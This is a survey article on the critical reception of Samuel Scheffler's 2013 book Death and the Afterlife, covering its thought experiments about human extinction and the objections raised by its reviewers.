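# Reviews and reception of Samuel Scheffler's Death and the Afterlife

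## Scheffler's argument and who reviewed it

*Death and the Afterlife* is a 2013 book by Samuel Scheffler, a moral philosopher and professor at New York University, published by Oxford University Press. Scheffler uses the word "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other human beings on earth after one's own death, which he calls the collective afterlife. He does not use the word in its religious sense, and he believes that death ends a person's existence for good. He argues that if we stopped believing in the collective afterlife, we would stop caring about much of what fills our days, and that in one respect humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. Between 2014 and 2017 the book drew reviews in four general periodicals and at least nine academic ones.

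The book grew out of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values that Scheffler gave at Berkeley from 13 to 15 March 2012. NYU Law's *How People Who Don't Yet Exist Matter More to Us Than People Who Do* takes its headline from the title of the first lecture; the second was "How the Present Depends on the Future". Three philosophers, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Susan Wolf, commented at Berkeley. The book adds a third lecture, which Scheffler had given at the University of Chicago the year before. It also includes written commentaries by the same three philosophers and by Niko Kolodny, who edited the volume, with Scheffler's replies to all four. The New York Times published a short version, Scheffler's *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, on 21 September 2013.

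Scheffler first explains how he uses two words. Someone who values a garden, in his sense, believes it is valuable, but also has feelings about how it fares, thinks those feelings are warranted, and treats the garden's needs as reasons to act. By "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, which in the first instance means people who, like him, expect no personal life after death. This lets him report his own reactions while leaving open how many readers share them, and some reviewers did not.

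### The asteroid and the last generation

The argument in Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012), the published text of the Berkeley lectures, opens with what he calls the doomsday scenario. Suppose you know that you will live a normal lifespan, and that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. How would you live in the meantime? Scheffler admits that he has not explained how you came by this knowledge or whether anyone else has it, and that nobody can check the answers. Peter Stone (2014), who reviewed *Death and the Afterlife* for the online journal Metapsychology, added that the asteroid would have to happen to arrive after you died, though this coincidence does not affect the argument.

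Scheffler thinks few people would shrug off the collision just because it would come too late to hurt them. If they mind an event they will never live through, they must care about more than their own experiences. Few would weigh the gains against the losses either, although the asteroid would end torture and genocide as well as love and friendship. From this he infers that we do not care only about getting the best consequences. Most people, he thinks, would feel dismay, because to value a thing is normally to want it to last, and the collision would destroy everything at once.

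The argument depends on what would happen to people's plans in the years before the collision. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer would be unlikely to find one in time, since it may be decades off, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Scheffler expects the scientist to see weaker reasons for carrying on, to care less how the work goes, and to doubt that it is worth doing at all. He expects much the same of engineers who work on earthquake safety, political reformers, people devoted to keeping a tradition or a nation alive, and many couples who would otherwise have had children. He is less sure about novelists, historians and theoretical physicists.

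Scheffler grants that it is always irrational to pursue a goal one knows to be out of reach, so this result may seem unsurprising. He is interested in the fact that the same scientist works cheerfully today, while fully expecting to die before anyone finds the cure. Everyone else's death would spoil the project for her in a way that her own does not.

The asteroid scenario is a flawed test, though, because it suddenly kills everyone you love who outlives you by a month, and horror at those early deaths could account for the whole reaction. Berel Dov Lerner (2015), reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in *Philosophy in Review*, explains Scheffler's second thought experiment, the infertility scenario, as his answer to this worry. It comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), which Alfonso Cuarón filmed in 2006. In the novel, no woman is known to have given birth for more than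 twenty-five years, and humanity is dying out, but everyone now living can still reach old age. If the prospect still appals us, fear for the people we love cannot be the explanation, because the people whose absence troubles us have no identity and never will.

James imagines a listlessness that dulls even the pleasures one would expect to last. In her novel, the government sets up national porn shops to keep up the public's interest in sex. The narrator, an Oxford don, keeps trying books, music, food and wine, but he rarely feels pleasure, and when he does it feels much like pain. Scheffler claims no special authority for a novelist's guesses, but he finds these plausible. He suggests that we may understand a good human life as one that has a place in a chain of generations, in which case even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might not offer the same rewards to the last generation.

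Scheffler needs only the weaker claim that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see little reason to pursue them, and grow emotionally detached from them. This is the afterlife conjecture, and he says openly that he is stipulating its truth. Nearly everything that follows rests on the conjecture, but the support for it consists of two imagined cases, a novel, and an invitation to agree. As Lerner notes, Scheffler refers to no psychological research. Wolf, in her commentary, and several reviewers challenge him on this point.

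### What matters more, and in what sense

Scheffler observes that everyone now alive will be dead in the not too distant future, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it and nobody lists it among the world's major problems. Mark Johnston, the philosopher who reviewed the book for Boston Review, counted this observation among the "gems" of the lectures. In the infertility scenario, people die no sooner than they otherwise would, but nobody comes after them, and that difference alone turns an accepted fact into a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in certain functional and motivational respects, the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

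Scheffler considers some other explanations. The people in the novel may be in shock because they grew up assuming that humanity would continue, whereas we have always known that we would die. Scheffler doubts this, because he thinks people who had known from childhood that they were the last generation would simply lack confidence from the start. Or perhaps the motive is self-interest, since the last generation will grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them. In that case, a supply of well-programmed robot carers should calm them, which Scheffler finds incredible. Both replies rely on what the reader will find believable, but the one about robots is better because it removes the selfish motive and lets us ask what is left.

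The second lecture reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. People who do not believe in a personal life after death still lead what Scheffler calls value-laden lives, spent in activities and relationships that they regard as worthwhile, although many people have thought that life would be pointless without such an afterlife. If the afterlife conjecture is right, people who stopped believing in humanity's future would find it much harder to lead such lives. That half of the comparison is still conjecture, but the first half is supported by the many contented unbelievers who can be observed.

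Scheffler writes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in "a very specific sense". He means that the prospect of humanity's imminent end would do far more damage to our ability to treat other things as mattering than the prospect of our own deaths does. He denies that we are less concerned with our own survival in general, or in all contexts. His main point is that we depend on future people more than we had noticed, not that we are more altruistic than we seem.

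He does go a little further than dependence. Given a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after him, and living longer as the only human being left on earth, Scheffler would choose the earlier death without hesitation, and he suspects that many of his listeners would too. But he attributes this mainly to his conviction that almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. In a footnote he adds a variant, suggested by Kolodny, in which living longer means that humanity perishes when you do, at a ripe old age. Anyone who still prefers to die sooner in that case cannot be doing so to escape loneliness.

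The argument also has a practical implication. People who worry about climate change or nuclear weapons usually appeal to our obligations to our descendants. Scheffler accepts these obligations but argues that we also have another kind of reason for concern, because our own ability to live well now depends on there being future generations.

Short statements of Scheffler's thesis tend to omit its qualification about functional and motivational respects. Amia Srinivasan, in *After the Meteor Strike* (2014), her review for the London Review of Books, presents the thesis as the view that a future for humanity is what matters to us most. Christopher Belshaw (2014), reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* for The Philosophical Quarterly, warned that the book "threatens to mislead" on this point, and quoted the dust jacket, Kolodny's introduction and Scheffler himself. Belshaw has a case, because in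 the sentence he quotes, Scheffler says flatly that the coming into existence of people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival. The qualification is in the sentence before it.

### Believing in a future and having one

So far the argument has been about our confidence that humanity will go on, which could be mistaken. Do our activities lose their point when we lose that confidence, or when humanity will in fact not go on?

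Scheffler distinguishes two dependency theses. The attitudinal dependency thesis is that many things matter to us only if we believe that humanity will go on. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we have good reason to care about those things only if humanity will in fact go on. He connects the two through an evaluative thesis, that the things themselves are valuable only if humanity has a future. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis.

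To show that most of us are committed to more than that, Scheffler imagines that people have lost heart because humanity is about to end, and that an all-powerful being offers to make things matter to them again. The being can either restore humanity's future, along with a fully justified belief in it, or hand out a drug that makes everyone believe, falsely, that humanity will survive. If only belief counted, the drug would do just as well. Scheffler assumes that we would not think so. Before taking it, we would judge that our drugged selves would be mistaken and that things would only seem to matter to them.

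The drug example shows that we accept the justificatory thesis, but Scheffler acknowledges that it does not show the thesis is true. People in the infertility scenario might lose confidence in activities that were just as valuable as before. He finds this hard to believe of cancer research or efforts to keep a community alive, but he is less sure about scholarship. A historian who gives up his planned research on Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or he might equally have discovered how much the value of his work had always depended on its place in a continuing human story.

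Evidence that people facing extinction would carry on as usual would count against the attitudinal thesis, while an argument that they ought to carry on, whatever they felt, would count against the justificatory one. A critic can make that argument and still accept everything Scheffler says about psychology.

The importance of some things does not depend at all on humanity's survival. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in an infertile world, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. A hotel on a Monopoly board would matter just as much during the game, since it never mattered outside it. Humanity's survival would still matter to people who knew it would not happen.

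### The third lecture

In the Chicago lecture, "Fear, Death, and Confidence", Scheffler argues that personal immortality would also undermine our confidence in our values, just as the imminent end of humanity would. As John Cottingham explains the core of the argument in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, our idea of a life essentially includes a beginning, a middle and an end, and love, labour, achievement and humour are values for us because of their role in lives of that shape. Scheffler agrees with Bernard Williams, who argued in "The Makropulos Case" that immortality would not be desirable, but he also thinks it is not unreasonable to fear death. The publisher, in a description that the bookseller Kriso reprints, sums up the two halves of the book by saying that we ourselves must die and others must live if we are to lead value-laden lives.

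Marc Davidson (2015) thinks the two halves of Scheffler's argument do not fit together. In "Death and the Afterlife", a review essay in *Ethical Perspectives*, he argues that the afterlife conjecture undermines Scheffler's own reasons for rejecting immortality.

### The reviews

Thomas Nagel's review, "After You've Gone", appeared in The New York Review of Books in January 2014. Scheffler had thanked Nagel, among others, for comments on the lectures. The paperback of Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2016) quotes Nagel calling the book "a superb example" of analytic philosophy at work on a question that concerns everyone. It also quotes praise from David Owens's review in the Times Literary Supplement and Taylor's (2014) in Analysis. Publishers choose favorable quotations, so these are poor evidence of what the reviewers doubted.

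Academic journals were still publishing responses to the book three and four years after it came out. In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* (2016), Thaddeus Metz defended Scheffler's conclusion on new grounds, appealing to our attachment to humanity's flourishing rather than our contribution to it. Frits Gåvertsson (*Samuel Scheffler's Death and the Afterlife*, 2016) and Steven Luper (2017) wrote shorter notices.

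| Reviewer | Outlet | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Nagel | The New York Review of Books | 9 January 2014 | Praise quoted on the paperback |
| Mark Johnston | Boston Review | — | Admires the lectures, rejects their main claims |
| David Owens | Times Literary Supplement | 21 February 2014 | Praise quoted on the paperback |
| Srinivasan | London Review of Books | 25 September 2014 | — |
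| Belshaw | The Philosophical Quarterly | April 2014 | Warns that the book may mislead |
| John Cottingham | Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews | 1 May 2014 | Superb, but neglects religious thought |
| Taylor | Analysis | 2014 | Praise quoted on the paperback |
| Stone | Metapsychology | 2014 | Sceptical: conclusions obvious or poorly supported |
| Lerner | Philosophy in Review | June 2015 | Mixed: doubts the predicted despair |
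| Davidson | Ethical Perspectives | 2015 | Disputes the novelty and the case against immortality |
| Metz | Faith and Philosophy | July 2016 | Accepts the conclusion for a different reason |
| Gåvertsson | Ethical Theory and Moral Practice | 2016 | — |
| Steven Luper | Journal of Moral Philosophy | 2017 | — |

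## Thomas Nagel's review, the praise and the dispute over originality

Thomas Nagel, who reviewed *Death and the Afterlife*, had taught Scheffler and became his colleague when Scheffler moved to New York University in 2008. Nagel later reprinted the review, under the title "After We've Gone", in *Analytic Philosophy and Human Life* (2023), a collection of his recent essays.

Nagel praises the way Scheffler argues. In lines from the review reprinted by the bookseller World of Books, he commends the book's "careful arguments, counterarguments, and comparative evaluation of alternative hypotheses", and adds that Scheffler has "opened up a new range of questions about life and death". The remark about alternative hypotheses is fair, since Scheffler compares his own explanation of why the last generation would despair with shock and self-interest, and tries to rule those out. But these compliments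 are not evidence that Nagel accepted Scheffler's prediction of despair, or the claim that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. Mark Johnston called the same lectures "wonderful" in Boston Review but rejected their main claims.

Nagel had taken a position on immortality, the subject of the third lecture, long before Scheffler's book appeared. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he called death "a great curse" and gave a short argument for wanting life never to end. If he could choose between dying in five minutes and living another week, he would always choose the week, unless his death would prevent something even worse. He would make the same choice at the end of each week, so he concluded "by a version of mathematical induction" that he would be glad to live forever.

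Bernard Williams, whose conclusion about immortality Scheffler shares, disagreed with Nagel. According to the New Statesman (2019), Williams held that an endless life could not be both constant enough to belong to one person and varied enough to be worth living, so Nagel would eventually find death a relief. The magazine suggested that the two sides may differ in temperament as much as in argument.

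Nagel's induction shows only that there is no particular week after which he would be ready to stop living. He could accept this and still think that a life that could never end would be bad. The induction also assumes that every further week would be as welcome as the last, which Williams denied. Scheffler does not have to name a week in which he would rather die. He can accept Nagel's weekly choice and still reject the conclusion, because his argument is about endless life, not long life.

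### Nagel on Scheffler's later book

In February 2026, twelve years after his first review, Nagel reviewed Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025) in the London Review of Books and gave a fuller account of what he values in Scheffler's approach. The book discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most people would rather have suffered two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. Parfit thought this irrational, since two hours of pain are worse than one whenever they occur. Scheffler replies that the preference suits creatures who can prepare for future pain or try to prevent it, but can do nothing about past pain except feel relieved that it is over. Nagel sides with Scheffler and calls Parfit's neutrality about when pain occurs a "rationalist folly".

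Nagel also reports Scheffler's discussion of why grief should ever fade, given that the death we grieve over is permanent. Scheffler answers that the mourner had reasons to get on with life all along, and these slowly regain their hold, although the reason for grieving remains.

In both cases Scheffler starts from a reaction that nearly everyone has and asks what makes it appropriate, where another philosopher might try to argue people out of it. Nagel describes Scheffler's work as "grounded in reality and respectful of ordinary thought". He finds that Scheffler pays more attention than most philosophers to the details of human relations and is less inclined to search for abstract general principles. His complaints are mild. He is "not gripped" by the problem Scheffler sees in reconciling a life that extends over decades with our confinement to the present moment, and he would have liked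 more about the kind of moral impartiality that Scheffler thinks is compatible with strong personal attachments.

*Death and the Afterlife* uses the same method, but with less evidence. People have much experience of grief, and of dreading pain and then being glad it is over, but none of belonging to the last generation. It is safer to respect ordinary thought about situations that people have been in.

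### What others praised

John Cottingham, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, called the book "about as good as analytic philosophy gets". He praised its lack of jargon and its meticulous argument, which he found demanding in the right way because it makes readers think through the implications of beliefs they already hold. He also thought the book returned philosophy to its proper subject, the large questions about the human condition.

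Cottingham compares the book with Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* because both end with a less self-centred picture of human beings. Parfit argues that personal identity over time is much less substantial than we suppose, so less separates one person from another. Scheffler finds it incredible that there should be no self and looks at what the self depends on, so readers who can't believe Parfit's metaphysics can still follow his argument.

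Cottingham makes one small mistake in saying that the asteroid arrives thirty years after our generation has died out. In Scheffler's scenario, it arrives thirty days after your own death. If anything, Cottingham's version is a harder test of Scheffler's view, since many of the people you love would already have died naturally by then.

Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 13*, a column for the New Statesman, explains the asteroid and infertile-world thought experiments to general readers and asks whether anyone could get worked up about the FA Cup with only a few seasons left to play. He concludes from Scheffler that we have more reason than we realised to guard against nuclear war and climate change. He also concludes that, although we usually describe such efforts as sacrifices we make because future people need us, it is just as accurate to say that "we need them".

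The second lesson summarizes well what is distinctive in Scheffler, but its practical use is limited. If we need there to be future people, we have a reason to prevent whatever would stop them from existing. A warmer climate that left our descendants poorer and sicker, but still numerous, would not obviously threaten what we need from them, so the case for preventing it would have to rest on our obligations, as it usually does. This is no objection to Scheffler, who offers his reason as an addition to those obligations, though a reader of the column might expect more from the idea.

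Edmonds also overstates the thesis. He concludes that we could not find value and meaning in our lives unless we were confident that humanity would endure, whereas Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is only that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. Edmonds writes that a historian's research seems to have worth only as part of a continuing human enterprise, but Scheffler raises that possibility about scholarship and leaves it undecided.

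Some of the most extravagant praise comes from endorsements. World of Books quotes Parfit calling the book "truly wonderful" and the philosopher Stephen Darwall calling it "utterly original in its fundamental conception". Scheffler thanks Parfit and Nagel, among others, for comments on the lectures. The same page quotes the journal Metapsychology on the book's "impressive intellectual firepower". The phrase is from Peter Stone's review, where he complains two sentences later that, for all the effort, the book's answers hardly improve on a short essay by Bertrand Russell.

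### Was the question new?

In his commentary, which is included in the book, Harry Frankfurt writes that the issues Scheffler raises are "pretty much original with him", and that Scheffler seems to have opened up "a new and promising field of philosophical inquiry". Frankfurt adds that this is not bad for a discipline in which many of the best minds have worked for close to three thousand years. The Oxonian Review, in a passage that World of Books reprints, similarly suggests that no Western philosopher in almost three millennia had examined these questions in a sustained way before Scheffler.

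Marc Davidson disputes this in his 2015 review essay. He notes that the book has been widely praised for pioneering a new field, but replies that similar thought experiments and analyses "have been well known in environmental ethics for more than three decades". That dates them to the early 1980s at the latest, about a decade before P. D. James published the novel from which Scheffler took the infertile world. It would not be surprising if environmental philosophers had got there first. They have to explain why anyone alive today should care about people born long after we have all died, and one natural way to find out is to imagine that there will be no such people. Davidson lists "self-transcendence", roughly the idea that people need to care about something beyond themselves, among the essay's keywords.

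Frankfurt said that nobody had treated the questions so systematically "so far as I know". His remark is good evidence that an eminent moral philosopher had not met these ideas before, but rather weak evidence that nobody had published them. Davidson's claim should carry more weight on the general idea that our present concerns depend on a human future, because he is writing about a literature that Frankfurt does not mention. It is less of a challenge to the originality of some of Scheffler's more particular claims. A philosopher in 1980 could have imagined the end of humanity without comparing our reaction to it with our calm about our own deaths, or arguing that we also need to be mortal.

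Davidson also finds something new in the book. He argues that, since people can do less and less as they grow old, Scheffler's conjecture gives them a reason to end their lives at that stage, even if they could afford to live longer. He thinks that the values Scheffler brings out offer a new perspective on collective arrangements for the elderly, which philosophers have usually discussed in terms of solidarity and reciprocity between generations. His conclusion about ending our lives is a startling one to draw from a book about why we need other people to survive us. Even someone who cares deeply about what happens after her death may have good reasons to want more years for herself, and Scheffler never denies this.

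### Stone, Russell and the charge of banality

Stone grants that Frankfurt is "almost certainly correct" about originality, but doubts that the new field is promising. He finds many of Scheffler's conclusions "rather obvious, even banal", such as that people who expect humanity to end soon will lose interest in projects that cannot be finished in time, or that an approaching asteroid might affect your interest in having children. The philosophical morals do not impress him either. If Scheffler has shown that we care about more than our own experiences, Stone argues, he has shown something that "only a lunatic or a philosopher would deny".

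Scheffler's own words also lend Stone some support. Near the start of the first lecture, Scheffler describes the attitudes he will discuss as very familiar, "almost embarrassingly so", and says that there is very little in the lectures that we don't, on some level, already know. But he adds that examining these attitudes can teach us something about ourselves, and that some of it may surprise us. The Oxonian Review made the same observation as Stone but counted it in the book's favour, saying that Scheffler's reflections seem obvious in retrospect, though most people had never registered them.

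The charge of banality is fair only to the opening steps of the argument. Scheffler takes it as a premise that we care about things beyond our own experience, and an argument is better off with premises that nobody disputes. He does not claim to have discovered this one, and in a footnote he connects it with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give us any experience we liked. His surprising claim is that the future existence of strangers matters more to us, in one respect, than our own survival. Stone does not call that claim banal, but he thinks Scheffler gives too little support for such claims.

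The comparison with Russell is more interesting. In "How to Grow Old", Russell compares a human life to a river that starts narrow, widens, and finally merges with the sea. He writes that an old man who sees his life this way will not fear death, "since the things he cares for will continue". Russell hoped to die while still at work, knowing that others would carry on what he could no longer do.

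Russell clearly has part of Scheffler's idea. A man who is at peace because the things he cares for will continue would lose that peace if they were not going to. But Russell is consoling the old, and he takes the continuation for granted. Scheffler asks what would happen to people of any age if they could not take it for granted, and answers that they would lose confidence in what they are doing now, long before they needed consolation about dying. Russell also thinks that the right view of one's life removes the fear of death, while Scheffler thinks that we may reasonably go on fearing death even though we need death. Stone passes over both differences in saying that the book offers "little advance" on Russell.

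Frankfurt's optimism has held up better as a forecast than Stone's doubt. Lerner predicted in 2015 that the book's champions would start a "cottage-industry" devoted to Scheffler's thought experiments, and philosophers did go on publishing about them. Continued publication does not refute Stone, however, who doubted whether anyone could establish much about a world so far outside human experience.

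### Religious thought about the end

Cottingham's one serious reservation, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also concerns earlier thought on the subject. He thinks it perfectly reasonable to set aside the religious idea of personal immortality, since the book is about a different kind of afterlife, but he objects that Scheffler and all four commentators then ignore the rest of religious thought. He writes that personal immortality is less central to religion than people often suppose, and that human finitude is a major theme of scripture. The Psalms describe a cosmos that will "wear out like a garment". Much biblical teaching assumes that the end may be near, or that nobody can know when it will come, and calls on readers in that position to show compassion and help people in distress. Cottingham finds "a certain cultural impoverishment" in treating such problems only through recent science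 fiction.

Scheffler limits his claims to people who do not expect a personal afterlife, and promises to return briefly to those who do at the end of the second lecture. This does not answer the complaint, because it considers religion only as belief in life after death, the one doctrine Cottingham was content to leave out.

The omission also matters to the argument, because Cottingham's examples suggest that communities have lived with the thought that the world might end soon and taken it as a reason to live well. These communities are closer to a real case than a novel about an infertile England, but they are still an imperfect test of Scheffler's conjecture. Many of their members also expected God to replace the world with something better, and an uncertain date is easier to live with than a fixed one.

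## Would people lose heart if humanity were about to end?

Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities if they knew humanity was about to end. Some critics doubt that anyone can know how people would react. Others think that people ought to carry on, however they might react.

### Evidence about a world nobody has lived in

Peter Stone points out that nobody has ever lived in a world without a collective afterlife, "or anything remotely like it". He therefore sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about such a world, including his own. To find out whether one thing causes another, we need cases with the cause and cases without it, but all our cases come from a world in which people expected humanity to continue.

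Stone also thinks Scheffler sets himself too easy a test when he hopes that his picture of apathy and despair will not seem "outlandish". Stone agrees that it doesn't, but says this falls well short of showing that the picture is accurate. Scheffler also says that we cannot assume we know what a good life would be for the last generation. Stone replies that if we don't know, that gives no support to Scheffler's own answer.

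Stone is right that the evidence is thin, but he exaggerates when he says that nothing remotely similar has happened. People have watched their own language or village die out, and others have learned that they have a year to live. These comparisons are imperfect, since the rest of humanity carried on in every case, but they still give us some evidence. Stone's scepticism is also a problem for Scheffler's opponents, because if intuitions about the last generation are worthless, we have no more reason to predict that people would rally than that they would despair.

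Lerner, who complained that Scheffler cites no psychological research, is not sure that people in an infertile world would despair. He expects many to turn to religion and hope for a miracle, as the Talmud advises people to do even with a sword at their necks. Scheffler's prediction therefore also depends on people accepting that the end is certain. In Scheffler's asteroid scenario, the Earth is destroyed thirty days after your death, whenever that is. Lerner says he would respond by taking great care of his personal safety, which is sensible because everyone gains if he lives longer.

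Lerner also suggests a more modest reading, on which Scheffler is asking how we imagine, from the comfort of home, that we would react. That question is easier to answer, and it may be enough if the aim is to clarify our present values. But this reading leaves out Scheffler's claim about what would happen to us, which is that the end of humanity would damage our ability to lead value-laden lives. What we imagine supports that claim only if we are good at predicting our own reactions. Mark Johnston, in Boston Review, doubts that he is. When he considers similar imaginary choices, he expects a systematic gap between what he thinks he would feel and what he would actually feel, partly because he wants to look good to himself.

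P. D. James's novel is weak evidence too. Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, notes that James's characters hoard goods because they know nobody will look after them in old age, and that this contributes to the breakdown of their society. Some of the collapse is therefore due to ordinary self-interest. Hiller adds that in Alfonso Cuarón's film the factions keep fighting even after a child is born, so the lack of a future may not be the root cause of the trouble. Agnes Callard, a philosopher who had given Scheffler written comments on his lectures, discussed a different scene in her essay for the magazine The Point. In the middle of a battle, people hear the baby cry and stop fighting just to look at it. She takes the scene to mean that future generations make good and evil possible for people now. The film can support either reading, so it is weak evidence for both.

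Hiller thinks that how much we value future people is an empirical question, and he urges philosophers to work on it with social scientists. Economists have found that people heavily discount benefits to future generations. But the psychologist Erik Erikson argued in 1950 that as people age, they tend to develop a deeper concern for later generations, known as "generativity", and psychologists have since found some evidence for this. These findings are about how much people care about future generations, whereas Scheffler predicts that people would despair if there were none. Someone who ignores the people of 2300 when buying a car might still be devastated to learn that there will be none. Hiller himself allows that thought experiments may reveal deep values that our consumer choices do not.

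### Would they be right to lose heart?

Susan Wolf, in the commentary printed with Scheffler's lectures, asks how people ought to react to the news that humanity was about to end. According to Cottingham's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf grants that the news would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Cottingham thinks her question is philosophically more interesting than what people would in fact do.

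Wolf's question also avoids Stone's objection, since we can answer it without making a prediction. But telling people to stop despairing is good advice only if their activities are still worth doing, and Scheffler doubts that all of them would be. To answer him, we need to examine what particular activities would lose.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman assumes that society does not fall apart, because it is obvious and philosophically uninteresting that violence and hunger would be bad for people. He then separates projects meant mainly to benefit people who do not yet exist, such as much medical research, from projects meant to benefit people already alive. He agrees that the first group would lose much of its value. But Scheffler suggests that the second group would lose value too, since we carry on these projects as parts of traditions that we expect to outlive us.

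Timmerman's counterexample involves Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will enjoy the sculpture, in the same way and to the same degree, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value the work less. He admits that reasonable people may disagree.

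This is a good example because it removes every ordinary way the future could matter to the sculpture. Scheffler could say that Alice's work belongs to a tradition of sculpture that will now end. But the tradition she learned from has already existed, and the infertility does not change that. Unless she hoped to pass something on, it is hard to see what her one evening's work has lost.

Timmerman makes a bolder claim about whole lives. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a certain total value, and then learns that humanity is ending. Her research is now worth less than she thought. If she can take up other projects that bring the total back to at least what she expected, the end of humanity need not be bad for her overall. He gives four reasons to think that most people could do this, provided that they have many years left and that the population starts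 at its present size:

- Most people's jobs already serve the living.
- New kinds of worthwhile work would appear, for therapists and for advisers who help people change careers, and adoption agencies would need more staff.
- People could stop making sacrifices for posterity and use up the earth's resources for their own comfort.
- There is already plenty of valuable work to do, such as fighting global poverty, where one person's effort or donations may save hundreds of lives.

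The fourth reason is the most persuasive, but if the researcher could do more good by fighting poverty, she could have done so before the bad news. Timmerman answers with a story about a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they arrive. They fill their days with other outings and have a better holiday than they would have had in the museum. The fire was good for them, although they could have chosen the better holiday all along. This seems right, but it means the researcher's compensation comes largely from having overlooked something better. That compensation is also available mainly to the early members of the last generation because, as Timmerman concedes, there will be fewer worthwhile projects as fewer people are left to help.

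He still thinks people would have reason to lament extinction, because the world will contain much less good than they had expected. We should likewise be sorry to learn that a black hole had destroyed a distant planet shortly before intelligent life was due to appear there. People would also lose particular things they had built their lives around. Someone who turned down jobs and saved money to have children could rightly grieve, even if her life turned out just as good in other ways.

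These reasons for grief offer another explanation of the horror we feel at Scheffler's scenarios. Alice can be appalled that humanity is ending and still think her sculpture worth finishing. If so, our horror is not evidence that we would stop valuing what we do, and Scheffler needs some further reason to expect that we would.

J. D. Gray (2017) argues that the infertile world is better evidence against Scheffler than for him. People there might come to value different things, but they could still have a robust sense of value. For instance, someone might work on a problem she never expects to be solved, because she finds using her intellect worthwhile in itself. Gray allows that the very last survivors would be lonely, but loneliness shows that people need company, which contemporaries can provide. Scheffler can't simply rely on the asteroid scenario instead, because he needs the infertile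 world to rule out fear for our loved ones as the explanation for people losing heart.

### The Alvy Singer problem

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother objects that "Brooklyn is not expanding", and the doctor assures him that it won't happen for billions of years. The scene is funny because the end is so far away. Scheffler says that if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's natural death, he might have a point. But humanity will certainly end eventually, which raises the question of why extinction soon would make so much of what we do pointless when extinction later doesn't.

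Scheffler takes it as a fact that distant extinction rarely troubles us. We seem to need humanity to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths, but not forever. He is not sure that we have a reason for this. He suggests that we do not know how to think about billions of years, because we make everyday judgments of importance on a much smaller scale. In his replies to the commentators, he admits that he has no solution.

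His suggestion that we fail to grasp large numbers may well explain why we stay calm, but it does not show that we are right to. This is a serious problem for the justificatory dependency thesis, which holds that our reasons depend on humanity's actual future. If any end is enough to remove those reasons, we are already mistaken to value what we do and have just failed to notice. Wolf instead starts from Alvy, who has ample time and reason to do some useful homework although the universe will end, and she thinks the same is true of people whose world will end much sooner.

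The length of the delay affects these judgments more than most commentators acknowledge. In an interview with Michigan Public (2013), Scheffler said that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end in ten or twenty years. But Alvy is nine, so he would die before he was thirty, and that alone would be enough to make his homework look pointless. Johnston imagines a delay of six months, but recognises that Alvy's early death could distort our judgment and turns to the asteroid to avoid the problem. In explaining the disagreement between Scheffler and Wolf, Cottingham puts the end about eighty years away, which is fairer because Alvy could live out his life.

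A cure for cancer found in your old age would help hardly anyone if the asteroid hit thirty days after your death, as in Scheffler's example, but it might save millions if the asteroid hit thirty years after, as in Cottingham's. Someone who would give up cancer research in the first case might sensibly continue in the second.

This suggests a partial solution to the Alvy Singer problem. A cure that helps people for a thousand years is nearly as worthwhile as one that helps them for a million, and both are far better than one that helps them for a month, so we don't need to find a date at which extinction suddenly begins to matter. The solution is less convincing for activities that are supposed to get their value from being part of a continuing human history, since it is unclear how much longer that history has to continue.

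### Johnston's Ponzi argument

Johnston argues that Scheffler's view risks implying that human life works like a Ponzi scheme. In a Ponzi scheme, a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones, so the scheme collapses when new investors stop arriving.

Johnston begins with Scheffler's claim that unless humanity has a future, the idea that things matter is under threat. He thinks anyone who accepts this will find it hard not to accept a stronger claim, that the future must also contain value-laden lives. Suppose our descendants will be Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or docile food for hungry aliens. Humanity has a future in both cases, but Johnston finds these futures at least as demoralising as having none.

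Since humanity will certainly end, the stronger claim implies that nobody has ever lived a value-laden life. Suppose that people can live such lives only if some people after them do so too. The last generation has nobody after it, so its members fail this test. The generation before it also fails, because the only people who follow it do not live value-laden lives. The same reasoning extends back to the first human beings. Johnston calls any requirement of this sort a Ponzi condition, because people could meet it only if humanity went on forever.

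The argument depends on the step from the weaker claim to the stronger one. If we need only that some human beings come after us, then the last generation lacks what it needs, but earlier generations do not, since each has successors, however miserable.

Johnston says he is unsure whether Scheffler is committed to the stronger claim. In *Flourishing and Finitude*, Antti Kauppinen uses the name "Brute Afterlifism" for the view that we need future generations merely to exist, and he thinks the little Scheffler explicitly says on the matter suggests that Scheffler holds it. In a footnote to the lectures, Scheffler says it matters to us that human beings survive even though their values will change in ways we cannot foresee and might not welcome. But he also describes the future we take for granted as a "thriving, ongoing enterprise", and in his replies he allows that things might be different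 if we thought our successors would be irredeemably depraved.

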